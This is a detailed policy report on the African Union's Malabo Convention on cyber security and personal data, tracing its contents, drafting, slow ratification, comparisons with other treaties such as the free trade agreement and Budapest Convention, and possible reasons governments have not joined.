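# Why regional digital governance treaties stall and what that predicts for AI rules in Africa

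## What is the Malabo Convention, and how does an African Union treaty become binding?

The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention, is a treaty that commits African states to pass laws on online commerce, personal data and cybercrime. The African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, adopted it on 27 June 2014 at a summit in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea. It entered into force almost nine years later, on 8 June 2023, and binds only the states that have ratified it. The convention is separate from the Malabo Protocol, a treaty adopted at the same summit that would give a planned African court the power to try international crimes.

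The Assembly, made up of the member states' heads of state and government, adopts the AU's treaties. The AU Commission, its secretariat in Addis Ababa, organises the drafting and holds the official instruments. The AU also recognises eight regional economic communities, blocs of neighbouring states such as ECOWAS in West Africa and SADC in southern Africa, some of which make their own law.

### What the Convention contains

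The treaty the African Union (2014) adopted has 38 articles, most of which tell governments what their own laws must provide. Articles 2 to 7 cover electronic transactions. Anyone who sells online must give buyers a name, a full address and, where the business is on a public register, its registration number. States must prohibit direct marketing to people who have not agreed to receive it. An electronic document has the same evidential value as a paper one if a court can identify its author and trust that it is intact. A signature made with a secure device and backed by a digital certificate has the force of a handwritten one. The preamble lists the lack of such rules among the main obstacles to electronic commerce in Africa.

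Articles 8 to 23 cover personal data and depend on an independent data protection authority, which each state party must set up to enforce the rules. The authority's members may not sit in government, run a business or own shares in technology companies, and they take instructions from no one. The state must give the authority the staff, equipment and money it needs. Organisations have to declare most processing of personal data to the authority and get its permission before they handle biometric or genetic data. The authority can warn or fine organisations that break the rules, or withdraw their authorisation, and in an emergency it can block the processing.

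The Convention gives people the right to see the data held on them and to have errors corrected or erased. Article 14 also bars decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate that person, which is the closest the data chapter comes to a rule on AI. The Convention also covers processing for defence, public security and criminal prosecution, but subject to exceptions in other laws already in force, which leaves states considerable room to avoid its rules.

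Articles 24 to 31 cover cyber security and cybercrime. Each party must adopt a national cyber security policy and give an institution the legal authority to respond to incidents. It must criminalise breaking into computer systems, intercepting private data and forging data to pass as authentic, and it must treat the use of digital technology as an aggravating circumstance in fraud and theft. Two provisions look more current now than they probably did in 2014. The definition of child sexual abuse images includes computer-generated ones, and Article 29 requires states to make vendors submit digital products to independent experts for vulnerability and safety assessments and then disclose the flaws.

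The Convention's provisions on cooperation between states are much thinner. Parties that have no agreement on mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state obtains evidence from another, undertake only to "encourage the signing" of such agreements. A prosecutor in Ghana therefore cannot use the Convention by itself to compel help from Zambia, although both states are parties. The compliance provisions are similarly light. Article 32 provides for a monitoring mechanism "to be established", which would report to the AU's Executive Council on each party's progress, and Article 34 leaves disputes to negotiation, mediation or other peaceful means. The treaty sets no penalty for a state that ratifies it but does not implement it.

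### Drafting, 2009 to 2014

The political mandate came from two meetings cited in the preamble. Ministers responsible for information and communication technologies adopted the Oliver Tambo Declaration in Johannesburg on 5 November 2009, and the Assembly took up the subject at its summit in Addis Ababa from 31 January to 2 February 2010.

The slide presentation *The Malabo Convention* describes the drafting that followed. The first draft appeared in 2011 as a convention on "Confidence and Security in Cyberspace", a title that did not mention personal data. The AU's committee of communication ministers endorsed the draft in Khartoum in 2012, and consultations with interested groups ran into 2013, when opponents launched an online petition against the Convention. Ministers of justice cleared the legal text in 2014, and the Assembly adopted it that June, after several postponements. This was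 a little over four and a half years after the Johannesburg declaration, and the treaty then took about twice that long to enter into force.

### From adoption to national law

Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state. Many states then sign, which signals that they intend to join. Under general treaty law, a signatory should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. Signing the Malabo Convention does not in itself bind a state to it, because its first article defines a state party as a member state that has ratified or acceded. *Treaties and Protocols on Regional Integration*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), instead describes the decision to sign as legally binding in itself.

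A state can join the Convention without signing it. Article 35 opens the treaty to "signature, ratification or accession", and accession gives the same final consent as ratification. Senegal became the first party in 2016 without having signed, and eight of the first fifteen parties took the same route. Several early signatories, including Benin, had still not ratified when the treaty came into force.

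Each state ratifies a treaty under its own constitution, in a process that usually involves the cabinet and parliament. The state then has to deposit the instrument, the formal document recording its consent, with the Chairperson of the AU Commission. In practice the Commission's Office of the Legal Counsel receives it. The African Union's *Signing Ceremonies and Deposit of Instruments of Ratification during COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) records that the office was still taking deposits during the pandemic, including those of Burkina Faso and Mali for the treaty creating the African Medicines Agency. Deposit can add a long delay. Cabo Verde ratified the Malabo Convention in November 2020 but deposited its instrument only in February 2022, and its ratification did not count during those fifteen months.

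Article 36 brings the Convention into force thirty days after the Commission receives the fifteenth instrument of ratification. Data Protection Africa (2023) reported that Mauritania deposited it on 9 May 2023 and gave 8 June as the date of entry into force. It also made the common mistake of stating that all 55 AU members would then have to bring their laws into line. Entry into force bound only the fifteen states that had deposited their instruments. A state that joins later is bound from when it joins, and a party can leave on one year's written notice.

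Under Article 37, the Assembly can amend the Convention, but an amendment enters into force by the same rule as the original. Adding AI rules to the Malabo Convention would therefore require another fifteen ratifications.

The remaining step is domestication, which turns treaty duties into national law that courts and agencies can apply. African constitutions handle this step differently. In monist states, a ratified treaty becomes part of the law directly. Article 98 of Senegal's constitution, for example, ranks a ratified treaty above ordinary statutes from the day it is published, provided the other party also applies it. In dualist states, a treaty has no effect in the courts until parliament passes a law to carry it out. Section 12 of Nigeria's constitution gives a treaty the force of law only to the extent that the National Assembly has enacted it. French- and Portuguese-speaking states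 usually apply treaties directly, while English-speaking states usually require an act of parliament. Namibia is one exception among the English-speaking states, because its constitution makes binding international agreements part of national law.

Whether a state is monist matters less for the Malabo Convention than it may appear. The convention's criminal provisions oblige states to "take the necessary legislative and/or regulatory measures" to create crimes, but do not define crimes that a judge could apply, so even in Senegal nobody could go to prison under Article 29 alone. A court also cannot create a data protection authority. The articles on individual rights are more complete. Article 17, which lets people ask an organisation what data it holds on them, is precise enough that a judge in a monist state could in principle enforce it without further legislation. Most of the rest needs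 a national statute, a budget and staff in any legal system.

A government that ratifies a treaty but never passes laws to implement it is still in breach of its obligations to the other parties. UNECA restates the general rule that states must perform treaties in good faith and may not use their internal laws as an excuse. In a dualist state, though, a citizen can do little about that breach in a domestic court.

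### Soft law and the ECOWAS alternative

Much of what the AU produces on digital matters never goes through these steps. Strategies, declarations, policy frameworks and model laws are soft law, which guides governments without binding them. Examples include the Oliver Tambo Declaration and the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which the AU's Executive Council endorsed in 2024. Such documents are complete once adopted because no state has to ratify them, which also means that no state can violate them.

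ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States, has tried to make binding law without waiting for ratification. It used to legislate mainly through protocols and conventions, which national parliaments had to ratify. In its *45th Ordinary session of the Authority of Heads of State and Government*, ECOWAS said it changed course because those ratifications took so long that they were "paralyzing the integration process". A treaty amendment published in its official journal (ECOWAS, 2006) replaced protocols and conventions, for most purposes, with acts that need no ratification. The amendment itself needed ratification by nine states to take full effect, so the heads of state applied it provisionally from the day they signed it.

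| Instrument | Who adopts it | Effect on member states |
|---|---|---|
| AU convention | Assembly | Binds states that ratify or accede, once in force |
| AU strategy or declaration | Assembly, Executive Council or ministers | Not binding |
| ECOWAS supplementary act | Heads of state and government | Binds all members without ratification |
| ECOWAS regulation | Council of Ministers | Applies directly in every member |
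| ECOWAS directive | Council of Ministers | Binds members to the objective; each chooses the means |
| ECOWAS recommendation | Council of Ministers or ECOWAS Commission | Not enforceable |

An early use of the new system was the Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection, which ECOWAS (2010) adopted in Abuja on 16 February 2010, four years before the Malabo Convention. The Convention's data chapter follows the Act closely, in places almost word for word. Both texts exclude the same people from membership of the data protection authority and give the authority the same scale of sanctions, from a provisional withdrawal of authorisation to a fine. West African governments had thus accepted most of the Convention's data duties before the AU text existed.

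It is less clear how firmly they had accepted them. The 2006 amendment provides that supplementary acts enter into force after publication by the ECOWAS Commission. Article 48 of the 2010 Act also requires publication in the official gazette of *each* member state, so on a literal reading a single government that failed to print the Act could delay it for everyone. Article 14 is also unclear, because it first provides that each member state "shall establish" a data protection authority and then that any state without one "shall be encouraged" to do so.

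The ECOWAS route in effect removes ratification and deposit, but member states must still domesticate a supplementary act. The 2010 Act obliges each member to establish a legal framework for data privacy, which means passing a law. The lawyer Francky Lukanda (2026), in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework*, describes the result of the Act as common principles with fragmented implementation across member states.

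ECOWAS has since replaced that act. Government experts and data protection authorities approved a draft revision in Accra in November 2024, according to ECOWAS's *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act A/SA.1/01/10* (2024). The ECOWAS Parliament gave a favourable opinion on 15 May 2026, as allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) reported. The heads of state adopted the revised act in Lungi, Sierra Leone, on 19 July 2026, according to ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2026). Adoption came twenty months after the experts approved the draft, and the revised act does not need to be ratified by member states.

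The faster route covers fewer countries, because a supplementary act applies only to ECOWAS members. There have been twelve since Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left in January 2025. Niger is outside the revised act but remains a party to the Malabo Convention, which it joined in 2022. Lukanda expects national implementation to follow in the twelve member states, so businesses and citizens in each country still depend on what their own legislature does.

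## How slow was its ratification, and is that unusual?

The Malabo Convention took 107 months, just under nine years, to enter into force. That is slow for an AU treaty, as most of those with a recorded entry date took less than five years. But the African Road Safety Charter took more than ten years, and the Malabo Protocol, which the AU adopted on the same day as the Convention, had one ratification after a decade.

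### Who has joined

The newest official count appears to be the African Union's (2024) status list of 8 July 2024. Sixteen states had deposited their instruments by then, another 13 had signed without ratifying, and the remaining 26 had done neither. Equatorial Guinea, which hosted the summit that adopted the treaty, was among the 26, as were Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya and Morocco. Nigeria and South Africa had signed, but only in January 2024 and February 2023 respectively, and neither had ratified, so none of Africa's five largest economies was a party.

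No state signed in 2014. Benin signed first, in January 2015, and the 21 signatures came over nine years, seven of them after July 2021. Signing has been a poor predictor of ratification. Rwanda ratified seven months after signing, while Mauritania took just over eight years. Benin and Guinea-Bissau signed in January 2015 and had still not ratified in July 2024.

The table lists the deposits in order. A dash in the second column marks a state that joined by accession, without signing.

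| State | Signed | Deposited | Months since previous deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | – | 16 August 2016 | 25.7 (from adoption) |
| Mauritius | – | 14 March 2018 | 18.9 |
| Guinea | – | 16 October 2018 | 7.1 |
| Namibia | – | 1 February 2019 | 3.5 |
| Ghana | July 2017 | 3 June 2019 | 4.0 |
| Rwanda | April 2019 | 21 November 2019 | 5.6 |
| Mozambique | June 2018 | 21 January 2020 | 2.0 |
| Angola | – | 11 May 2020 | 3.6 |
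| Congo | June 2015 | 23 October 2020 | 5.4 |
| Zambia | January 2016 | 24 March 2021 | 5.0 |
| Togo | April 2019 | 19 October 2021 | 6.9 |
| Cabo Verde | – | 5 February 2022 | 3.6 |
| Niger | – | 16 March 2022 | 1.3 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | – | 3 April 2023 | 12.6 |
| Mauritania | February 2015 | 9 May 2023 | 1.2 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | January 2016 | 15 February 2024 | 9.3 |

The first deposit came about 26 months after adoption. The next fourteen came 5.8 months apart on average, with a median gap of four and a half months. Two long gaps, 19 months after Senegal's deposit and nearly 13 after Niger's, made up almost 40 per cent of the time those fourteen took. Deposits did not speed up after the treaty entered into force, as only São Tomé and Príncipe deposited an instrument in the following thirteen months.

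Delays between ratifying the treaty and depositing the ratification explain very little of its slow progress. Most states deposited within three months of ratifying. Cabo Verde took fifteen months, but this did not change when the treaty took effect, because Mauritania's deposit would have been the fifteenth either way.

### The claim of 20 ratifications

*The Malabo Convention*, a campaign page by the Youth Democracy Cohort, gives a higher figure of 20 ratifications "as of 2026" but cites no source and doesn't list the states. The claim is plausible, since four more deposits in two years would fit the earlier pace, but no AU list confirms it, and 16 is the last figure that anyone can check state by state. The Gambia had still not joined in October 2025, when a vice-chairperson of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights urged governments to ratify, as allAfrica's *Gambia* reported.

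Some trackers overstate the treaty's reach in another way. Digital Policy Alert's *African Union*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists Algeria, Egypt and Kenya as implementers of the Convention, although none had signed it by July 2024.

### Other treaties compared

The table compares the Convention with six other African treaties and three from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The months run from adoption to entry into force or, for treaties not yet in force, to the latest date with a reliable count of ratifications.

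| Treaty | Adopted | Ratifications needed | Entry into force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Continental Free Trade Area agreement | 21 March 2018 | 22 | 30 May 2019 | 14 |
| African Medicines Agency treaty | 11 February 2019 | 15 | 5 November 2021 | 33 |
| Malabo Convention | 27 June 2014 | 15 | 8 June 2023 | 107 |
| African Road Safety Charter | 30 January 2016 | 15 | 12 March 2026 | 121 |
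| Free movement protocol | 29 January 2018 | 15 | Not by July 2025 (4 ratifications) | 90+ |
| Malabo Protocol | 27 June 2014 | 15 | Not by mid-2024 (1 ratification) | 120+ |
| Digital Trade Protocol | 18 February 2024 | Apparently 22 | Not by September 2026 | 31+ |
| Budapest Convention on cybercrime | 8 November 2001 | 5, including 3 Council of Europe members | 1 July 2004 | 32 |
| Updated Convention 108 on personal data | 18 May 2018 | 38 since October 2023 | Not by the end of 2025 | 91+ |
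| Council of Europe AI convention | 17 May 2024 | 5, including 3 Council of Europe members | Not by the end of 2025 | 19+ |

AU members ratified the free trade agreement much faster than the Malabo Convention. According to the African Union's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the Agreement* (2023), 44 states signed on the day of adoption, and Ghana and Kenya deposited their ratifications seven weeks later. The agreement reached fifteen deposits in under eleven months, while the Malabo Convention took 106 months. The AU's general treaty table dates the agreement's entry into force to 22 May 2019, but the status list gives 30 May, thirty days after the twenty-second deposit on 30 April.

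All sixteen parties to the Malabo Convention have also ratified the free trade agreement. Guinea, Namibia and Cabo Verde ratified both treaties on the same day and deposited the ratifications together, so Cabo Verde's fifteen-month delay in depositing held up its trade ratification too. Another 31 states had ratified the trade agreement by September 2023 but were still outside the Malabo Convention in July 2024. Kenya, the clearest case, ratified the trade agreement in 46 days and has never signed the Convention. These 31 governments had working procedures for ratifying an AU treaty, whatever kept them out of the Convention.

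The medicines treaty, which sets up a continental agency to coordinate medicines regulation, started more slowly. Rwanda deposited the first ratification in January 2020, eleven months after adoption, and the African Union's *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the Treaty* (2023) shows that eleven of the first fifteen deposits came in 2021. Nine of those fifteen states, including Algeria, Benin and Zimbabwe, were not parties to the Malabo Convention in 2024. More states ratified the medicines treaty after it entered into force, bringing the total to 33, according to Health Policy Watch's *Thirty-nine of the AU’s 55 Member States Are Now Aligned*.

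The African Road Safety Charter is a useful comparison because it has nothing to do with digital policy and few governments would object to its aim. It commits states to road safety agencies, crash data systems and laws on speeding, drink-driving and seat belts. The World Health Organization lobbied for ratification at every level, in a region where nearly 250,000 people die on the roads each year. Even so, Mozambique deposited the fifteenth ratification only on 11 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *African Road Safety Charter Comes Into Force* (2026). The charter took fourteen months longer than the Malabo Convention to reach the same threshold, despite stronger outside support.

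The free movement protocol, which would let Africans live and work anywhere on the continent, dates from the same year as the free trade agreement, and the AU intended the two to work together. *Why don't all Africans have free movement within Africa?* (Kaledzi, 2025) reports that only Mali, Niger, Rwanda and São Tomé and Príncipe had ratified the protocol, although 32 other states had signed it. An AU commissioner told Kaledzi that security was the main worry for most governments. The free trade agreement entered into force in 14 months, while the protocol had four ratifications after seven and a half years, even though the two had the same institutions and nearly the same starting date.

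The heads of state adopted six treaties on 27 June 2014, so comparing them is another way to hold the institutions constant. The charter on decentralisation and local government entered into force on 13 January 2019, after four and a half years, about half the time the Malabo Convention needed. The Malabo Protocol had only 15 signatures and one ratification after ten years, according to ALC African Radio's *PATROL-AFRICA ‘regrets dismal ratification’ of the Malabo Protocol*. Angola was the one state to ratify, and Legalbrief's *Angola becomes first AU state to ratify Malabo Protocol* noted that fourteen more ratifications were needed. The AU updated its list for the protocol in June 2026, so the count may have risen since those reports.

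The Malabo Convention is near the slow end of a wider sample of treaties. The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters* gives dates of entry into force for sixteen treaties adopted since 2000, and their median wait from adoption was 37 months. The typical wait is longer than that, because the median leaves out treaties that never entered into force and some that did but are missing from the table, including the medicines treaty and the Malabo Convention itself. Some treaties took longer than the Convention. The revised convention on nature conservation, adopted in 2003, took thirteen years, and the 1996 treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone took a little over thirteen.

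### The Digital Trade Protocol

The free trade area has since adopted its own digital treaty, the Digital Trade Protocol, which the Assembly approved on 18 February 2024. The protocol sets common rules on matters such as cross-border data flows, digital payments and online consumer protection. It appears to need 22 ratifications to take effect, as the founding agreement did.

The Digital Trade Protocol had probably received no ratifications by September 2026, 31 months after its adoption. Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026) reports that the free trade area's main protocols were still waiting for their first ratifications that month, and that its organisers hoped Ghana and Kenya would help to secure them. The Digital Trade Protocol belongs to that second phase, but the AU publishes no status list for it to confirm this. The Malabo Convention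 had one party, Senegal, at the same age.

The digital protocol's slow ratification does not show that its subject is the obstacle, because protocols on other subjects have been slow too. The Assembly adopted a protocol on the right to a nationality on the same day, and two years later it had no ratifications or signatures either, according to the Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative. The second-phase protocols on investment, competition and intellectual property are a year older and were also short of support. The founding trade agreement was ratified quickly, but the detailed rules that followed have not been.

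### African, digital or neither?

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, took 32 months to enter into force, partly because it needed only five ratifications. With the same threshold, the Malabo Convention would have entered into force in July 2019, thirty days after Ghana deposited its ratification, but that would still have taken 60 months. The Budapest Convention also reached its fifteenth ratification sooner, in about 56 months against 106 for the Malabo Convention, although the Council of Europe and the African Union had similar numbers of members. The lower threshold therefore explains only part of the difference.

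The update to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on personal data, has been much slower to take effect. It originally needed every party to the old treaty to ratify, and since October 2023 it has needed 38 ratifications. By 2025 it had about 33, more than twice as many in seven years as the Malabo Convention gathered in nine. It would have taken effect years ago if it had needed only fifteen, as the Malabo Convention did.

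The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, too recently to tell us much about the pace of ratification. It was not in force at the end of 2025, but the Budapest Convention was not in force that soon after opening for signature either.

Long delays are therefore not unique to African treaties or to digital ones. African states brought the free trade agreement into force faster than the Council of Europe did any of the three digital treaties in the table, and their road safety treaty took longer than their cyber security treaty. The Malabo Convention was still unusually slow among treaties that entered into force. It took nearly three times the AU median, and about twice as long as the Budapest Convention took to reach the same number of ratifications. The AU and its free trade area have produced only two binding digital treaties, which is too few to rule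 out that digital subject matter has a smaller effect on the delay.

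## Why did so many governments not ratify?

Governments rarely explain why they have not ratified a treaty, and the AU publishes little that would help. The Assembly meets behind closed doors and releases neither minutes nor voting records (Engel 2019, *The 2007 African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*), so outsiders cannot tell which states had doubts about a text when they adopted it.

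Most explanations for why governments did not ratify the Malabo Convention come from lawyers, researchers and campaigners. Some blame its text or the way the AU drafted it. Others point to national laws that already served the same purpose, slow procedure, reluctance to give up control, or how little a state gains by joining. Each is plausible for some country, but a useful explanation should also fit the sixteen states that did join and the AU treaties that moved much faster.

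### Three subjects in one ageing text

The Convention combines electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime, which most countries regulate in separate laws. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* reports the criticism that this combination makes clashes with existing national law more likely. Combining them also means several ministries have to agree before a government can ratify, and an objection to one chapter can hold up the other two. A draft dated 1 January 2011, which the African Union (2011) prepared with UNECA, already covered all three subjects.

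EU Cyber Direct names no government that stayed out because the Convention covers too many subjects, and other treaties give that explanation little support. The African Road Safety Charter covers a single subject but took longer than the Convention to take effect. The free trade agreement covers goods, services and dispute settlement, and it took effect far sooner.

EU Cyber Direct also gives an example of the Convention clashing with national law, but the example is wrong. It says that Article 2(1)(a) seeks to abolish gambling, including betting and lotteries, as a cyber security measure. In the text the African Union adopted, Article 2 requires states to let people trade online freely, except in gambling, legal representation and the work of notaries. The exception leaves each state free to license, restrict or ban online betting. The article is in the chapter on electronic transactions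 and does not concern cyber security.

The age of the text is a more serious complaint. EU Cyber Direct notes that the drafting dates from 2011 and that parties may need to add newer crimes such as ransomware attacks. Diallo (2024), in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention*, finds that the Convention does not adequately address the legal problems raised by technologies that have since emerged or matured, including artificial intelligence, blockchain and connected devices. Both are right about the gaps, but the timing of the ratifications does not fit this explanation. Only two states had joined by the middle of 2018, and thirteen more joined over the next five years, as the text became more dated.

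The Council of Europe argues that the cybercrime chapter covers only some of the offences in the Budapest Convention and lacks some of the powers needed to investigate them. The Council runs the Budapest Convention, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the criticism is correct on at least one point. Article 31 provides for searching computers, copying data, ordering people to preserve it for up to two years and intercepting communications in real time, but unlike the Budapest Convention, it does not provide for ordering a company to hand over stored customer records.

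The opposite complaint is that the chapter gives the state too much power. Otieno (2025), in *Accession to the Malabo Convention and the Future of Data Governance*, warns that governments could use its broad provisions to restrict speech or extend surveillance. Article 29, for example, requires states to criminalise online insults that target people for belonging to certain groups, including groups defined by political opinion. Article 31 allows interception "where information needs so require" but sets no time limit and does not restrict it to serious crimes. Article 25 requires national cyber security laws to respect constitutional rights and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, but it leaves states to work out how.

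These are good reasons for civil society groups to oppose the treaty, and opponents launched a petition in 2013, but they are weaker reasons for a government not to ratify it. A government that wants wide powers over online speech would welcome Article 29. One that does not could pass a narrower law, because the Convention leaves the exact definition of the crimes to national parliaments.

The wording of Article 31 may have discouraged ratification more than critics have noticed. It gives the preservation and interception powers to "the investigating judge", an office from French-style legal systems that Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa do not have. Twelve of the sixteen parties inherited their legal traditions from France, Belgium or Portugal, and the other four are Ghana, Mauritius, Namibia and Zambia. A state without investigating judges could still give the same powers to a magistrate,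 so the wording is inconvenient but does not prevent ratification. Algeria, Morocco and Benin have not ratified either, although their law is also French-influenced.

### Who took part in the drafting

Accounts differ on how widely the AU consulted on the draft. EU Cyber Direct reports that the AU Commission held only three workshops to validate it with member states, that civil society and business had very little part in them, and that some states became involved only in later efforts to improve the text. Diallo describes a process that included legal experts, cyber security specialists, officials and civil society. Both accounts could be partly true, because the AU consulted interested groups in 2012 and 2013, after it had written the first draft.

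The last stage before the summit is better documented. Government legal experts met in Addis Ababa from 6 to 14 May 2014, and justice ministers followed on 15 and 16 May. According to the African Union's *The Report, the Draft Legal Instruments and Recommendations* (2014), the ministers approved eight legal instruments. They argued at length over the Malabo Protocol, especially over whether serving presidents and senior officials should be immune from prosecution, and debated the powers of the Pan-African Parliament. The report covers the cyber security treaty in two short paragraphs. The AU's legal counsel presented the draft, and the ministers "considered and adopted" it. They also asked the Commission to check that the instruments read well and matched across the AU's four working languages.

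Ministers may have passed the text quickly because the experts had already settled it, or because few ministers thought it important. The lack of objections at that meeting did not predict later support. Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all attended, and none was a party to the treaty ten years later.

Thirteen of the 38 states at the ministers' meeting had joined the Convention by July 2024, compared with three of the other 17 AU members (Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire and São Tomé and Príncipe). This gives some support to the idea that states ratify what they have helped to prepare. But the numbers are small, and governments that send ministers to AU meetings may already take AU treaties more seriously.

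### Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Kenya is the best-documented case of a government that stayed out of the treaty and then changed its mind. It passed the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act in 2018 and the Data Protection Act in 2019, and Otieno finds that the two laws overlap substantially with the treaty's requirements.

Kenya's Cabinet approved accession to the Malabo Convention in 2025. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), the country's data protection authority, took charge of the national consultation and called for written submissions, as ODPC's *Kenya Undertakes Stakeholder Consultations on Accession to the Malabo Convention* announced. *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (Naliaka, 2026) reported on 8 September 2026 that the treaty was still waiting for the National Assembly's approval.

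Naliaka describes a policy brief on Kenya's delay, commissioned by the civil society organisations Mzalendo Trust and Oxfam Kenya. The brief attributes part of the delay to a widespread belief that Kenya's own laws are more modern or robust than the Convention. It responds that Kenya still lacks AI regulation, cross-border enforcement and safeguards for rights, and calls the Convention the "missing link". This response is not very convincing, because the Convention's only rule close to AI is its limit on automated decisions, and on cross-border cases it merely encourages states to sign agreements with one another. Its data rights would add something only where they go beyond the 2019 Act. A better argument in the brief is that only parties can propose amendments, so Kenya would have to join to improve the text.

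The brief also urges the Cabinet to approve ratification promptly, although the Cabinet had already done so. Either part of the brief was written before that decision or the approval was less final than it appeared.

A belief that its national laws were better may explain why Kenya has stayed outside the Convention since 2019, but not its first four years outside, when those laws did not yet exist. Otieno similarly describes South Africa as choosing to build its own framework around its Protection of Personal Information Act, and says Nigeria aligned many of its practices with the Convention through its data protection regulation and Cybercrimes Act without ratifying. Both countries signed late, South Africa eight and a half years after adoption and Nigeria nine and a half, and had not ratified by July 2024. Neither government seems to have objected to the text in principle or treated it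 as a priority.

Nigeria had another reason not to hurry. As an ECOWAS member, it already had data protection duties under the 2010 Supplementary Act, which the Convention's data chapter follows closely. Ratifying would have changed little about its obligations to its neighbours on personal data.

However, national laws are a weak explanation for the continent as a whole. Senegal has had a data protection law since 2008 and was the first state to join. Ghana passed its own in 2012 and joined in 2019. Diallo, using United Nations figures from 2023, counts 39 African countries with cybercrime laws and 33 with laws on electronic transactions and personal data. (He also counts 28 without the latter, which cannot be right because the two numbers add up to more than Africa's 54 countries.) Many states with such laws have joined and many others have not. Having a national law could make a government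 more or less likely to ratify, because a government that already has a regulator and a cybercrime act has fewer changes to make but would also benefit less.

### Slow procedure and too few lawyers

Kenya's parliamentary records can help check how much of the delay comes from procedure. The National Assembly took four and a half months to deal with the treaty on the African Medicines Agency, receiving it on 1 December 2022 and finishing debate on 13 April 2023, according to the Parliament of Kenya (2025). It took seven months for the Bamako Convention, an African treaty on hazardous waste. The Kigali amendments, which add climate-warming gases to the global treaty on the ozone layer, also took seven months, according to a list that Kenya's National Assembly (2026) published in August 2026.

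Kenya's National Assembly takes less than a year to deal with a treaty once it receives one, so the long delays come earlier. African states adopted the Bamako Convention in January 1991, and Kenya's government brought it to parliament almost 32 years later. The Cabinet took about eleven years to decide on the Malabo Convention, and at least another year passed between that decision and a vote. Kenya can also move quickly, as it did when it ratified the continental free trade agreement in 46 days.

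Governments often give a treaty priority because of a particular event. In June 2026 Kenya's Cabinet approved accession to a 1977 African treaty against mercenaries. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) links the decision to reports that Russia's army had recruited more than 500 Kenyans to fight in Ukraine. No event has moved the Malabo Convention forward in the same way. Attackers hit the AU Commission, Kenyan government systems and Nigerian election infrastructure in 2023, and Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) credits the attacks with putting cyber security high on the summit's agenda. The heads of state told the AU Commission to speed up work on a continental cyber security strategy and agreed a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, but only São Tomé and Príncipe then ratified the convention. In September 2026 Kenya's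 parliament was collecting public views on a global cybercrime treaty, according to Capital FM's *Kenya moves to join global cybercrime treaty as Parliament seeks public views* (2026), but Kenya had still not ratified the Malabo Convention.

A shortage of lawyers is a problem at the AU itself, and in 2014 justice ministers recommended more staff and money for the Commission's Office of the Legal Counsel. But a shortage of lawyers is less persuasive as an explanation for why individual states have not ratified. Cabo Verde and São Tomé and Príncipe have both ratified with some of the smallest civil services on the continent, while Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa have not, despite having far more lawyers to call on.

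Paperwork also seems to account for little of the delay. Engel calculated that the first fifteen states to ratify the AU's democracy charter took an average of 22.4 months to ratify it after signing, then only 2.1 months to deposit the document. Deposit is an administrative step, whereas the period after signing is when ministries consult one another, cabinets set priorities and governments change. The Malabo Convention took even longer: the seven of its first fifteen parties that had signed it took about 43 months from signature to deposit.

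### Reluctance to give up control

The best statistical evidence on why African states hold back comes from human rights treaties. One study of 15 human rights agreements, adopted over about fifty years by the Organization of American States, the AU and the AU's predecessor, uses event-history analysis to estimate how a state's characteristics affect its chance of ratifying at each point in time, if it has not already done so. In the Americas, where member states lead the drafting, the benefits that democratic and democratising governments expect from commitment helped explain which states ratified. In Africa, where experts do most of the drafting, those benefits were not important, and the loss of sovereignty and the relative power of states mattered more.

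The finding fits the Convention. Commission officials and experts wrote most of the text, and none of Africa's five largest economies had become a party by July 2024. But the analysis pools the treaties and does not fully explain why some attract far more ratifications than others within the same organisation.

A 2018 statistical study of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights reached a different result on democracy. At the time, 30 of the 55 AU members had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The study found strong support for the idea that governments in transition to democracy join to "lock in" their reforms, making them harder for a later government to undo. The likely burden of compliance and a government's ideology, legal tradition and region also had significant effects.

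The two results can be partly reconciled. A government can lock in a reform only if an outside body, such as a court, can object when a later government reverses it. Most of the AU's human rights treaties offer much weaker supervision than a court. The Malabo Convention has no court or penalties, and its drafters left the monitoring body for later, so a reforming government could not use it to bind its successors.

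Engel made a simpler comparison for the democracy charter, which the AU adopted in January 2007 and which entered into force five years later. He compared the Freedom House scores of the first fifteen states to ratify with those of the states that had not signed by January 2012. On a scale where 1 is free and 7 is not free, the ratifiers averaged 4.13 for political rights and 3.95 for civil liberties, compared with 4.5 and 4.36 for the non-signatories. The gap is small for a treaty about democracy. Chad, Ethiopia and Rwanda ratified early, while Botswana and Cabo Verde had not signed. Engel concludes that a government's record is only weakly linked to its decision to ratify, and that only country-by-country research could establish the motives.

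The same scores are no better at distinguishing the countries that joined the Malabo Convention from those that did not. Cabo Verde, which had the best possible score in 2012, and Ghana, which was close behind, have both joined, but so have Angola, Mauritania and Rwanda, which were near the worst score. South Africa and Botswana scored well and have not joined.

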